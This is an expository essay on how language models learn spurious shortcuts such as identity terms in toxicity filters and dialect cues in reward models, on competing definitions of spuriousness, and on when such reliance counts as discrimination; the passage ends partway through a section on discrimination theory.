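# Spurious features and demographic bias in language models: when a shortcut becomes a fairness harm

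## Shortcuts, protected attributes and language models: the background

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Companies use such models to filter comments, sort job applications and answer questions. In each of these tasks, a model can rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Sometimes the cue carries information about a person's race, sex, religion or disability, and the model's errors can then fall mainly on people who share that characteristic. Two groups of researchers study this problem with different tools. Robustness researchers examine whether a model still performs well when its data change, while fairness researchers examine whether it treats groups of people acceptably.

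The standard example is a filter for abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe models that Jigsaw, a Google unit, built to find "toxic" comments, roughly those rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The sentence is harmless, but many of the training comments that contained "gay" were abusive. The word appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

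### Why training permits a shortcut

Some vocabulary helps to explain the error. The comment is the *input*. The *label* is the answer that human raters attached to it, toxic or non-toxic. A *classifier* is a model that takes an input and predicts its label. *Training* adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to make the average error on $n$ labelled examples as small as possible:

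$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the prediction for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the true label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction moves away from the label.

The formula doesn't account for why a feature predicts the label, so using any predictive feature lowers the sum. The word "gay" was very predictive. In a held-out sample of the same comments, 9.6% were toxic. Combining that with the two frequencies above, Bayes' rule gives the toxic share of comments containing "gay" as about 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%, which is six times the base rate. A classifier therefore reduces its average error by raising its score for comments that contain the word.

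By the same arithmetic, harmless comments containing "gay" make up about 0.2% of the data, or some 270 of the 127,820 training comments. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Dixon and colleagues write that their models were capable of using context, but saw so few counterexamples in training that there was "no error signal" to force the distinction. The problem didn't show in the overall score either. Their baseline model reached 0.96 on general comments, on a scale where 1 means that every toxic comment ranks above every harmless one.

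In this setting the word "gay" is a *spurious feature*, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in the data but that, for some stated reason, should not drive the prediction. A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is a *shortcut*.

Newer systems have the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently rely on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also missed hateful messages that used coded language instead of these terms, so the shortcut produces both false positives and false negatives. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, ran several detectors on machine-written text. In the material about gay people, Jigsaw's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity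 scorer, correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. One harmless text that detectors flagged begins "Gay people are awesome". These counts call for some caution, because the pattern disappeared when Becker and colleagues checked the original study's results, and they suspect that their choice of cut-off scores was responsible.

### A shortcut with no demographic content

Many shortcuts have nothing to do with anyone's identity. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. "Spielberg" received a high positive weight because many of the director's films have good reviews. "Seagal", the surname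 of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, received a more negative weight than "failure".

The shortcut works for as long as critics like Spielberg's films. If he makes a bad one, its negative reviews will also contain his name, and the classifier may call them positive. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because developers usually take their test examples from the same collection as their training examples, so the name is associated with praise in both. Wang and Culotta therefore picked out the cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, and measured accuracy on those separately.

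They treat the toxicity problem as another instance of the same thing. Words for an ethnic group go with the toxic label because people harass that group, not because the words themselves are toxic. This seems right as an account of training, but the two cases differ in one respect. The film classifier gets into serious trouble when the world changes, while the toxicity filter can fail without any change. The 270 or so harmless comments were in the original data, so a filter that fails on them fails under the conditions it was built for.

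### Protected attributes and proxies

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The list varies by law. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) uses seven attributes that US federal anti-discrimination law covers: gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. California's employment law also covers marital status, medical condition, genetic information and veteran status, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024).

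A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. California's rules on automated hiring, which took effect on October 1, 2025, define the term more narrowly, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" (DCI Consulting, *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet*, 2026). The difference matters for language models because they can combine many cues that are each only loosely correlated with the attribute. A *demographic shortcut* is a shortcut whose cue is a protected attribute or a proxy for one.

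Texts rarely come with a record of the writer's race or sex, but they often contain clues to such attributes. Some state them directly, as in "I am a gay man." Pronouns usually indicate gender. Names suggest gender, ethnicity and sometimes religion, and human readers act on them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which fictitious job applications under names like Emily or Greg received callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those under names like Lakisha or Jamal. Still, nobody can reliably infer a particular person's race from their name.

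Ordinary vocabulary also carries demographic information. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found that "presiding" and "oversee" were over-represented in men's biographies, and "kisses" and "romantically" in women's. Deleting every name and pronoun would leave these differences in place. Similarly, *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that fairly simple models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

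Dialect may be the richest source of demographic information, because it affects grammar, spelling and word choice at once. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models matched versions of the same reasoning problems, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. Yang then recorded each model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and trained a simple classifier to guess the dialect from those numbers alone. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy stayed above 86% when the text was split into single characters instead of the usual word fragments. The models' internal states therefore contain information about dialect, but finding out whether an answer depends on that information requires a test in which the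 answer can change.

### Subject, author and user

A demographic cue can be about different people. Dinan and colleagues distinguish between the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. For language models, the useful distinction is between the *subject* (whom the text is about), the *author* (who wrote it) and the *user* (who gives it to the model and receives the output).

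The comment "I am a gay man" is about its author, but "gay people are just like everyone else" could have been written by anyone. Dixon and colleagues designed their method for the common situation in which nobody has demographic data on authors, so it examines only the words in the comment. Dialect, however, is a clue to the author's demographic group, whatever the comment is about.

Sometimes the correct label for a post depends on who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. The same word can express solidarity between members of a group and contempt from someone outside it. On 300 posts annotated by community members, none of the eight language-model systems tested reliably matched the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The simple remedy of making a model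 ignore every demographic cue would therefore remove information it needs to read such posts correctly.

A chat system can also treat its user unfairly. Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI, call fairness towards the user "first-person" fairness and contrast it with the "third-person" fairness owed to people whom a system ranks or assesses, such as loan applicants. Both can matter in one conversation. In their example, a user named Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. Either woman's name could make the letter worse, so a test that varies only Lakisha's name would miss any effect of Emily's.

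### How a model turns text into a decision

One of the three kinds of model that recur in this research is the *fine-tuned classifier*, which starts as a general language model already trained on a large body of text. Developers add a final layer that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each label, then continue training on labelled examples. The score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, and the effects depend on what happens to text that scores above it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the subject becomes harder to discuss. But if the site sends those comments to its reviewers first, it might publish them sooner than the rest, at the expense of everyone else.

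A *chat model* begins with next-word prediction. Its text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training minimises the average surprise at each token given the ones before it:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgments of which answers people prefer. In use, the model produces its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so a demographic effect is a difference between two distributions of replies, and a single pair of replies proves little. The model may also make an explicit decision, as in content moderation. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and Chance and Chang describe platforms turning to language models that receive the moderation policy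 as written instructions. One of these, Google's ShieldGemma, computes the probability that the answer to whether a text breaks the policy is "Yes", and Chance and Chang count any probability above 0.5 as a violation.

Often, however, the model's decision is part of a prose answer, such as a recommended salary or a piece of medical advice. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of identity in a user's writing shifted answers in all five areas it covers: medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 varied with the identity attached to the same question. Eloundou and colleagues found much less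 bias. Changing only the user's name produced no significant difference in the quality of ChatGPT's responses by gender or race, and harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs on random English prompts. These results need not conflict, because the models and tasks differ. A first name also gives a model less information about identity than a whole message in the user's own words, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that varying names cannot capture bias tied to writing style.

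Developers train many chat models using a *reward model*, which scores answers according to human preferences. People compare two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score $r$. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards high-scoring answers, so a shortcut in the reward model can pass into the chat model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on mainstream White English, and often scored African American English lower. But Yang found that reward models gave *higher* scores to isolated tokens exclusive to African American English, while the penalties on full passages of reasoning varied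 with the task and the model. In tests by Eloundou and colleagues, however, stereotyping was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

Training produces the "Spielberg" shortcut and the "gay" shortcut in the same way, so what makes the demographic shortcut different? How can we measure the demographic shortcut when the cue may concern the subject, the author or the user, and the output may be a score or a paragraph of advice? Should those measures be combined with measures of robustness, or would that hide something each shows separately?

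## What makes a feature spurious

Calling a feature spurious means claiming that a model should not use it, and researchers give different reasons why not. Three cues illustrate the differences: a pair of exclamation marks in a product review, the word "not", and the word "gay" in an online comment. Each can correlate strongly with a label in training data. Most people would want a classifier to ignore the exclamation marks, but almost nobody would want it to ignore "not". How it should treat "gay" depends on the rest of the comment.

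### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with tides and moonlight. The tidal range helps predict how bright the night will be, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not change the light. This suggests testing for causation by changing one variable and checking whether the other changes.

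A favourable review stays favourable without its exclamation marks, so their correlation with the label is spurious. Deleting "not" from "not worth the money" reverses the verdict, so "not" has a causal effect on the label. Whether "gay" affects the label depends on how the comment uses it. Replacing it with "tall" in "I am a gay man" leaves a harmless comment harmless, but when a commenter uses "gay" as an insult, the same replacement may remove the insult.

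A correlation that fails this test can still be useful. Tidal range, for example, will keep predicting moonlight for as long as the moon orbits the Earth. Machine-learning researchers also can't easily run the test, because they usually work with data that has already been collected and can't intervene in the world that produced it. Perhaps for that reason, few of them use the causal definition.

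### The reasons researchers give

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and sorted them by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave several reasons, so the counts add up to more than 287.

| Reason for objecting | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: the correlation fails in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: the cue has nothing to do with the task | 104 | 36% |
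| Harmfulness: using the cue does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness: a person doing the task would not use the cue | 53 | 18% |
| Causal: the cue does not cause the label | 12 | 4% |

*Relevance* is an intuitive criterion, but applying it requires an exact description of the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding a tench, a freshwater fish, from the image collection ImageNet. ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though anyone describing the picture would mention the person. In text, exclamation marks are relevant to how strongly a reviewer feels about a product, but not to whether the reviewer liked it. A group's name is irrelevant to whether a comment is rude, but a moderator applying a policy against attacks on protected groups needs to know whom the comment attacks.

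*Generalizability* is the most common reason, and it looks the most objective because anyone can test a model on new data, but no correlation holds in all possible data. The researcher therefore has to say which new data matter, and according to Bell and Wang researchers rarely do. Exclamation marks may stop predicting praise on a site with more critical customers, and "not" may stop predicting complaints among reviewers who use "not bad" as high praise. Unfortunately, the correlation between "gay" and abuse generalizes well. Bell and Wang describe the online abuse of minority groups as a stable fact, and they call the resulting correlation between mentions of those groups and toxicity *non-spurious*, though harmful to use.

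Failure to generalise is therefore the wrong objection to the toxicity filter's cue. Requiring the cue to work in every subset of the data, including harmless comments about gay people, would rule out every imperfect cue, because each one fails on the subset where it is wrong.

Judging *human-likeness* requires some knowledge of how people do the task, and people differ. Much of the psychological evidence comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception change substantially elsewhere. Human habits are also not always worth copying. A hiring model that favoured applicants named Emily and Greg over those named Lakisha and Jamal, as real employers did, would be human-like but unfair.

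*Harmfulness* is the reason that most directly covers "gay", but it is no reason to object to exclamation marks. Its weakness is that someone must decide which harms count. If a user asks an image generator for a nurse and gets mostly women, the pictures match the profession's actual gender balance but also reinforce a stereotype. Some researchers object to any use of a protected attribute, even when it harms no one. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, and researchers routinely treat gender as a spurious cue for hair colour. Bell and Wang doubt that this shortcut would do significant harm.

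They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends more than anything in the data. This is right, since counting words can't show that a filter should leave harmless comments about gay people alone. Someone has to decide what the filter is for. But once they have, the remaining judgments need not be arbitrary. Wang and Culotta, whose film classifier picked up "Spielberg", call a word's correlation genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from not knowing some slang or abbreviation.

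The intentions of people other than the developer also matter. A company may be satisfied with a comment filter's average accuracy while the people whose comments it deletes are not. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let parties with different interests, including users, define the tests a model must pass.

### Confounding, selection and purely spurious associations

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) also begin with human judgment, informally defining a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They then use causal diagrams to work out where such a dependence comes from.

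Let $X$ be a text, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the information that should not influence the prediction. In one of their examples, the task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful ($Y$), and the analyst does not want the prediction to depend on whether the review is positive or negative ($Z$). Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that $Z$ does not affect. The topic of the review might belong here.
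- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part that has no effect on $Y$, although $Z$ may affect it. A stock phrase of praise that no reader finds helpful would belong here.
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part that $Z$ affects and that in turn affects $Y$. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

In this example the text comes before the votes, but in other tasks the order is reversed. A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes both the star rating and the words of the review, so predicting the rating from the words means inferring a cause from its effect, which is called *anti-causal prediction*. The same split applies, but $X_Y^{\perp}$ now means the part that $Y$ does not affect.

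A model often uses $X_Y^{\perp}$ even though $X_Y^{\perp}$ has no causal connection with the label. Doing so can improve its predictions because $X_Y^{\perp}$ carries information about $Z$, which may correlate with $Y$ for either of two reasons. Under *confounding*, an unobserved common cause influences both. If books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are also readier to click "helpful", then positive reviews will collect more votes even if they are no more helpful. Under *selection*, the correlation comes from how people assembled the data. Suppose half of all horror films and half of all romantic comedies are good, so that genre is unrelated to quality. A data set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews might include most of the romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films, in which case "horror" would predict a high rating in that data set.

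Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ *purely spurious* if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

Given $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Without confounding or selection, $X_Z^{\perp}$ alone would be enough to predict the label.

Exclamation marks fit this definition if they only reflect a habit, $Z$. The habit affects the punctuation, but the punctuation does not affect whether the review is favourable. The word "not" doesn't fit because it helps determine the label, so it belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$.

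For the toxicity filter, let $Z$ be the group that a comment mentions. Hostile commenters both single out gay people and write abuse, so confounding by hostility explains part of the correlation between $Z$ and the toxicity label. If confounding explained all of it, the association would be purely spurious. But where "gay" is itself the insult, the mention affects the label directly. Real comment sections contain both kinds of case, so the association is probably not purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether a mixed association counts as spurious, but some of their theorems about fairness and distribution shift assume a purely spurious one.

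### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that mixed cases are the normal ones in language. They express the difference between exclamation marks and "not" with two probabilities, which measure what happens to the true label $Y$ when someone edits the text:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{cue replaced}} \neq y \,\big|\, \text{cue present},\ Y = y\big)$$

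$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{cue added}} = y \,\big|\, \text{cue absent},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the cue would lose its label if something else replaced the cue. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to a text would give it the label. Joshi and colleagues average both over the contexts in which the cue could occur. The film title "Titanic" scores close to zero on both for positive sentiment. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency because adding it to a review is likely to make the review positive.

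"Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. The example comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second contradicts it by saying that the differential will not grow. If "not" is blanked out, a reader can no longer tell what the label should be.

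Joshi and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice. They added "!!" to a quarter of the examples in MNLI, a large collection of inference problems, so that 90% of the examples with "!!" had the label "neutral". They compared this cue with word overlap, a feature with high necessity that measures the share of words two sentences have in common. They then gradually erased each cue from the internal representations of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Accuracy changed little when they erased the punctuation but dropped sharply when they erased overlap. Overlap works together with the other words in a sentence pair, so erasing it removed information the model needed.

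High necessity also makes a cue hard to test. A tester can remove exclamation marks and check that the prediction stays the same, but removing "not" should change the prediction. The tester must instead keep the cue and vary the rest of the sentence, so the result also depends on the new sentences. When two sentences shared most of their words but the first did not imply the second, RoBERTa got 93.6% right on examples from MNLI and 56.2% on a purpose-built set with less familiar grammar. A researcher who saw only the first figure could conclude that the model barely relies on word overlap, while one who saw only the second could conclude that it relies on it heavily.

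"Gay" has low sufficiency for the toxic label, since adding the word to a harmless comment rarely makes it abusive. Its necessity is between that of "!!" and that of "not", because many abusive comments would remain abusive if the word were replaced, but some would not. How many depends on the comments and on what the label means. Replacing the word changes the label more often if "toxic" means "attacks a protected group" than if it means "rude". A model that must ignore the word therefore loses some useful information, as it would with reclaimed slurs.

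Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$, so a feature is not spurious at all only if it determines the answer in every context. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of nearly any feature in language. Estimating both probabilities is also laborious, since a person has to read the edited texts and relabel them.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

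*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but negation, metaphor or sarcasm can change its effect on the meaning, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. The paper argues that in a proper test of understanding, all labels should be equally likely given any single word.

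Their mathematics shows how easily real data depart from this ideal. Suppose there are two labels, and the person who collects the examples throws out a share $r$ of those in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, drawing a new example each time. The share of the word's examples that carry the "right" label is then

$$P(y \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ this comes to 67% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back down and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. For detection, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ with the share $p_0$ that chance would give over $n$ occurrences:

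$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

An extreme case is the word "nobody" in SNLI, another collection of inference problems. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found the word in 2,368 training examples labeled "contradiction" and in 13 with other labels. With three possible labels, that gives $z \approx 68$. A value of about 5 would be convincing even after correcting for the 28,000 different words that Gardner and colleagues tested.

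Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. One can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who think "amazing" is a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually does not change the sentiment, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

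Eisenstein also shows the opposite case, in which a word can affect sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common reviews: "the pizza was delicious", "the pizza wasn't delicious", "the pizza was disappointing" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Each of the four words that vary occurs in one favourable review and one unfavourable one, so no single word predicts the sentiment. Yet swapping "was" for "wasn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", reverses the sentiment every time. A dataset could therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test perfectly even though every one of these words affects the sentiment.

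Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word wouldn't change the label. "Pizza" and exclamation marks qualify, as does "gay" in comments where the word isn't part of the attack. "Not" doesn't qualify, and neither of the two tests distinguishes it from "delicious", so researchers who want to call negation spurious need a further argument. More generally, Eisenstein holds that nobody can define spuriousness without some knowledge of the task.

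Another objection is practical. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that context can change the meaning of a pair of words as well as that of a single word, so by the same reasoning pairs should be uninformative too, and then triples. Data balanced for every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would contain nothing to learn. They add that some default assumptions are useful. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who didn't assume so would often misunderstand what they read.

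Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but they object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their standard makes sense for testing reading comprehension. It is much less helpful for deciding what is wrong with a deployed toxicity filter, because under it "gay" has the same status as any ordinary insult.

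### From correlation to reliance to error

Much of the confusion about spurious features comes from treating three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that a cue correlates with a label, which is a claim about the data. The second is that a model relies on the cue, which is a claim about what the model learned in training. The third is that the model is wrong to rely on the cue, which is a judgment about the task and the people the task affects.

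A model does not necessarily rely on a cue that correlates with a label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten cues that correlate with labels in MNLI and tested whether BERT and RoBERTa use them. They had a language model edit out each cue while preserving the meaning, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. In a spot check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label, so the method is fairly reliable.

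They tested 13 words that predict sentiment in two collections of film reviews and found that BERT exploited none of them. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an edit would presumably replace one word of praise with another, and a model that relies heavily on words of praise would pass that test. The result does show that BERT did not rely on those particular words apart from their meaning.

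Weakening a correlation in the data may not stop a model from relying on it either. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples to make thousands of individual words less predictive of the label. On two of three data sets, the resulting models were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one. One likely explanation is that the reweighting made pairs of words more predictive. In SNLI, the average imbalance for a sample of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

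Models newer than BERT and RoBERTa also pick up superficial cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern and 40% in a pattern borrowed from another type. When they kept the usual pattern but swapped key words for their opposites, so that the fact was no longer the correct completion, the model still gave it 93% of the time. They found signs of the same behaviour in GPT-4o, which they had not specially trained. Dialects differ in grammar, so a sentence pattern can sometimes be a proxy for a protected attribute.

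Showing that a model relies on a feature does not show that the reliance is a fault. A sentiment classifier should rely on "not", and errs only if it ignores the words that "not" applies to. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten predictive cues, six of which contained identity terms, and both models relied on all ten when the edits removed overlapping cues together. The reliance on identity terms is a fault because many comments containing them are harmless, and the filter is supposed to let harmless comments through. A review classifier that treats exclamation marks as a sign of praise is also at fault, because it misreads annoyed customers who use them. But of the two, only the toxicity filter raises a fairness concern, because its mistakes fall on people who mention being gay.

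## When reliance on a demographic cue wrongs someone

A classifier that misreads film reviews because of a director's name is faulty, but few people would call it discriminatory. A shortcut becomes a fairness harm when its cue correlates with a protected attribute, the model relies on the cue, that reliance disadvantages identifiable people, and nothing adequately justifies the disadvantage. Critics dispute each condition, but together the conditions distinguish cases that otherwise look alike.

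| Cue the model relies on | Tracks a protected attribute? | Who bears a cost? | Is there a justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", to predict praise | No | Anyone misled by a wrong rating | No |
| Sex, to predict hair colour in CelebA | Yes | Almost nobody | No |
| "Gay", to predict abuse | Yes | People whose harmless comments a site deletes | No |
| Sex, to diagnose a disease that depends on it | Yes | A few patients, if the model uses it carelessly | Yes |

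In the medical case, sex is not a spurious feature. It changes the probability of prostate cancer, so it ought to affect the prediction, and a model that ignored it would give worse advice to everyone. But sex is a proxy for anatomy here, and a model that ruled out prostate cancer in a transgender woman would make a dangerous mistake. The justification for using sex therefore doesn't extend to cases where the medical record contains better evidence.

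### Which attributes count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Taken literally, this definition covers any trait, so a restaurant owner who refuses to serve Scorpios discriminates against them. Many philosophers find this too broad and require the trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat one another in many areas of life, as race and religion do.

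This explains why the film classifier's negative association with "Seagal" is not discrimination. The surname doesn't identify a group that employers, landlords and the police also treat badly. A recommendation service that used the classifier might still show the actor's films less often and cost him money, which would be unfair to him.

On a narrower view, only traits that define disadvantaged groups count. This fits the intuition that errors about gay people are worse than equally frequent errors about straight people. But it also implies that a hiring model that marked men down for being men would not discriminate against them, which is hard to accept. It seems better to count the attribute whichever group is harmed, and to treat a history of disadvantage as making the wrong more serious.

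*Differences that make a difference* defines discrimination as a rule-guided social practice that imposes unreasonable burdens, and rejects the usual list of attributes as an explanation of what is wrong with it. This definition has some appeal when applied to language models, which might treat people badly because of a habit of phrasing that no statute mentions. But it is hard to use in practice, because a model can use thousands of cues and a tester with no list of attributes has little idea where to start.

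Proxies make the condition harder to apply. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that postcode, income and past arrests all correlate with race, and that "racial proxy" has no obvious definition. Tschantz (2022) breaks the competing definitions into relationships that may hold between the variables, and concludes that the word "proxy" is more apt when more of these relationships hold. Treating proxies as a matter of degree suits language well, because dialect can be strong evidence of a writer's race, while the word "presiding" is only weak evidence that a biography is about a man.

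### Reliance without a motive

If discrimination requires a motive, such as that of a manager who fires a woman because he dislikes women, then a classifier cannot discriminate, because it has no motives. Only the people who build or use it can. The alternative is to ask whether the trait explains the disadvantage, usually with a counterfactual test of whether the person would have fared better without the trait.

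The counterfactual test can miss reliance. Suppose a comment contains two identity terms, and either alone is enough to push its score over the deletion threshold. Removing just one term doesn't change the decision, even though the model relies on both.

A deeper problem, raised by the philosopher Lily Hu, is that the tester must decide what to hold constant. Suppose a man fires a female employee for rejecting his sexual advances. Had she been a man, he would still have fired her if we hold constant his attraction to the employee, but not if we hold constant that he is attracted only to women. Choosing between these requires a view on whether the harassment was sex discrimination, which is the question the test was supposed to help us answer. Similarly, whether a Black applicant's letter would have scored higher had she been white depends on whether the imagined white applicant still writes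 in African American English.

A model can also harm people unfairly without relying on any demographic cue. An employer who fires everyone under 5′10″ doesn't use sex as a criterion, but far more women than men lose their jobs. Philosophers call this *indirect discrimination*. A language model could similarly disadvantage speakers of a dialect by interpreting their words less accurately. Benjamin Eidelson, among others, denies that indirect discrimination is discrimination in the moral sense, since otherwise a state that failed to increase school funding would be discriminating against poorer groups. Whatever we call these harms, a developer who tests only for reliance on a cue will miss them.

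### Who bears the cost, and why it matters

Researchers commonly divide the harms into two kinds. An *allocative harm* occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A *representational harm* occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. The toxicity filter can cause both, since it can keep gay people out of a discussion and treat the name of their group as an insult.

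Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, used this division to sort 146 papers on bias in language systems. They found that 30 papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers often measured stereotypes and then imagined their effect on tasks such as filtering job applications. Another 47 papers objected to "questionable correlations" between a system's behaviour and language typical of some group. Such a correlation may be a demographic shortcut, but calling it questionable doesn't establish whom it harms or whether it is justified. The survey covers papers only up to May 2020, before chat models became common, so its counts may not describe the field today.

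Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their example is African American English. A filter that scores the dialect as more offensive can worsen people's opinion of it, remove its speakers' posts and push speakers to change how they write. It also adds to penalties that speakers already face in schools, in court and when looking for housing. Several papers had shown that language tools work less well on the dialect, and some treated it as just another unfamiliar kind of text. An equal drop in accuracy on legal documents, for example, would be a robustness problem, but it would not add to such penalties.

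They also argue that representational harms matter in themselves, not only when they lead to a lost job, because language helps maintain the ranking of social groups. But it is often hard to name a victim, because millions of stereotyped answers may shift what people expect of a group even if no single answer changes anything. The cost condition should therefore require an identifiable group and a plausible way for its members to lose something, but not a named individual. The CelebA shortcut fails even this weaker requirement as long as nothing depends on the hair-colour label. If the police used the same classifier to search footage for a blond suspect, its errors about men could matter.

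### Can there be a wrong without a cost?

Suppose an employer fires a woman out of sexism but convincingly blames her performance. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns the truth. Many people think he still wronged her, and philosophers have used cases like this to distinguish the main accounts of wrongful discrimination.

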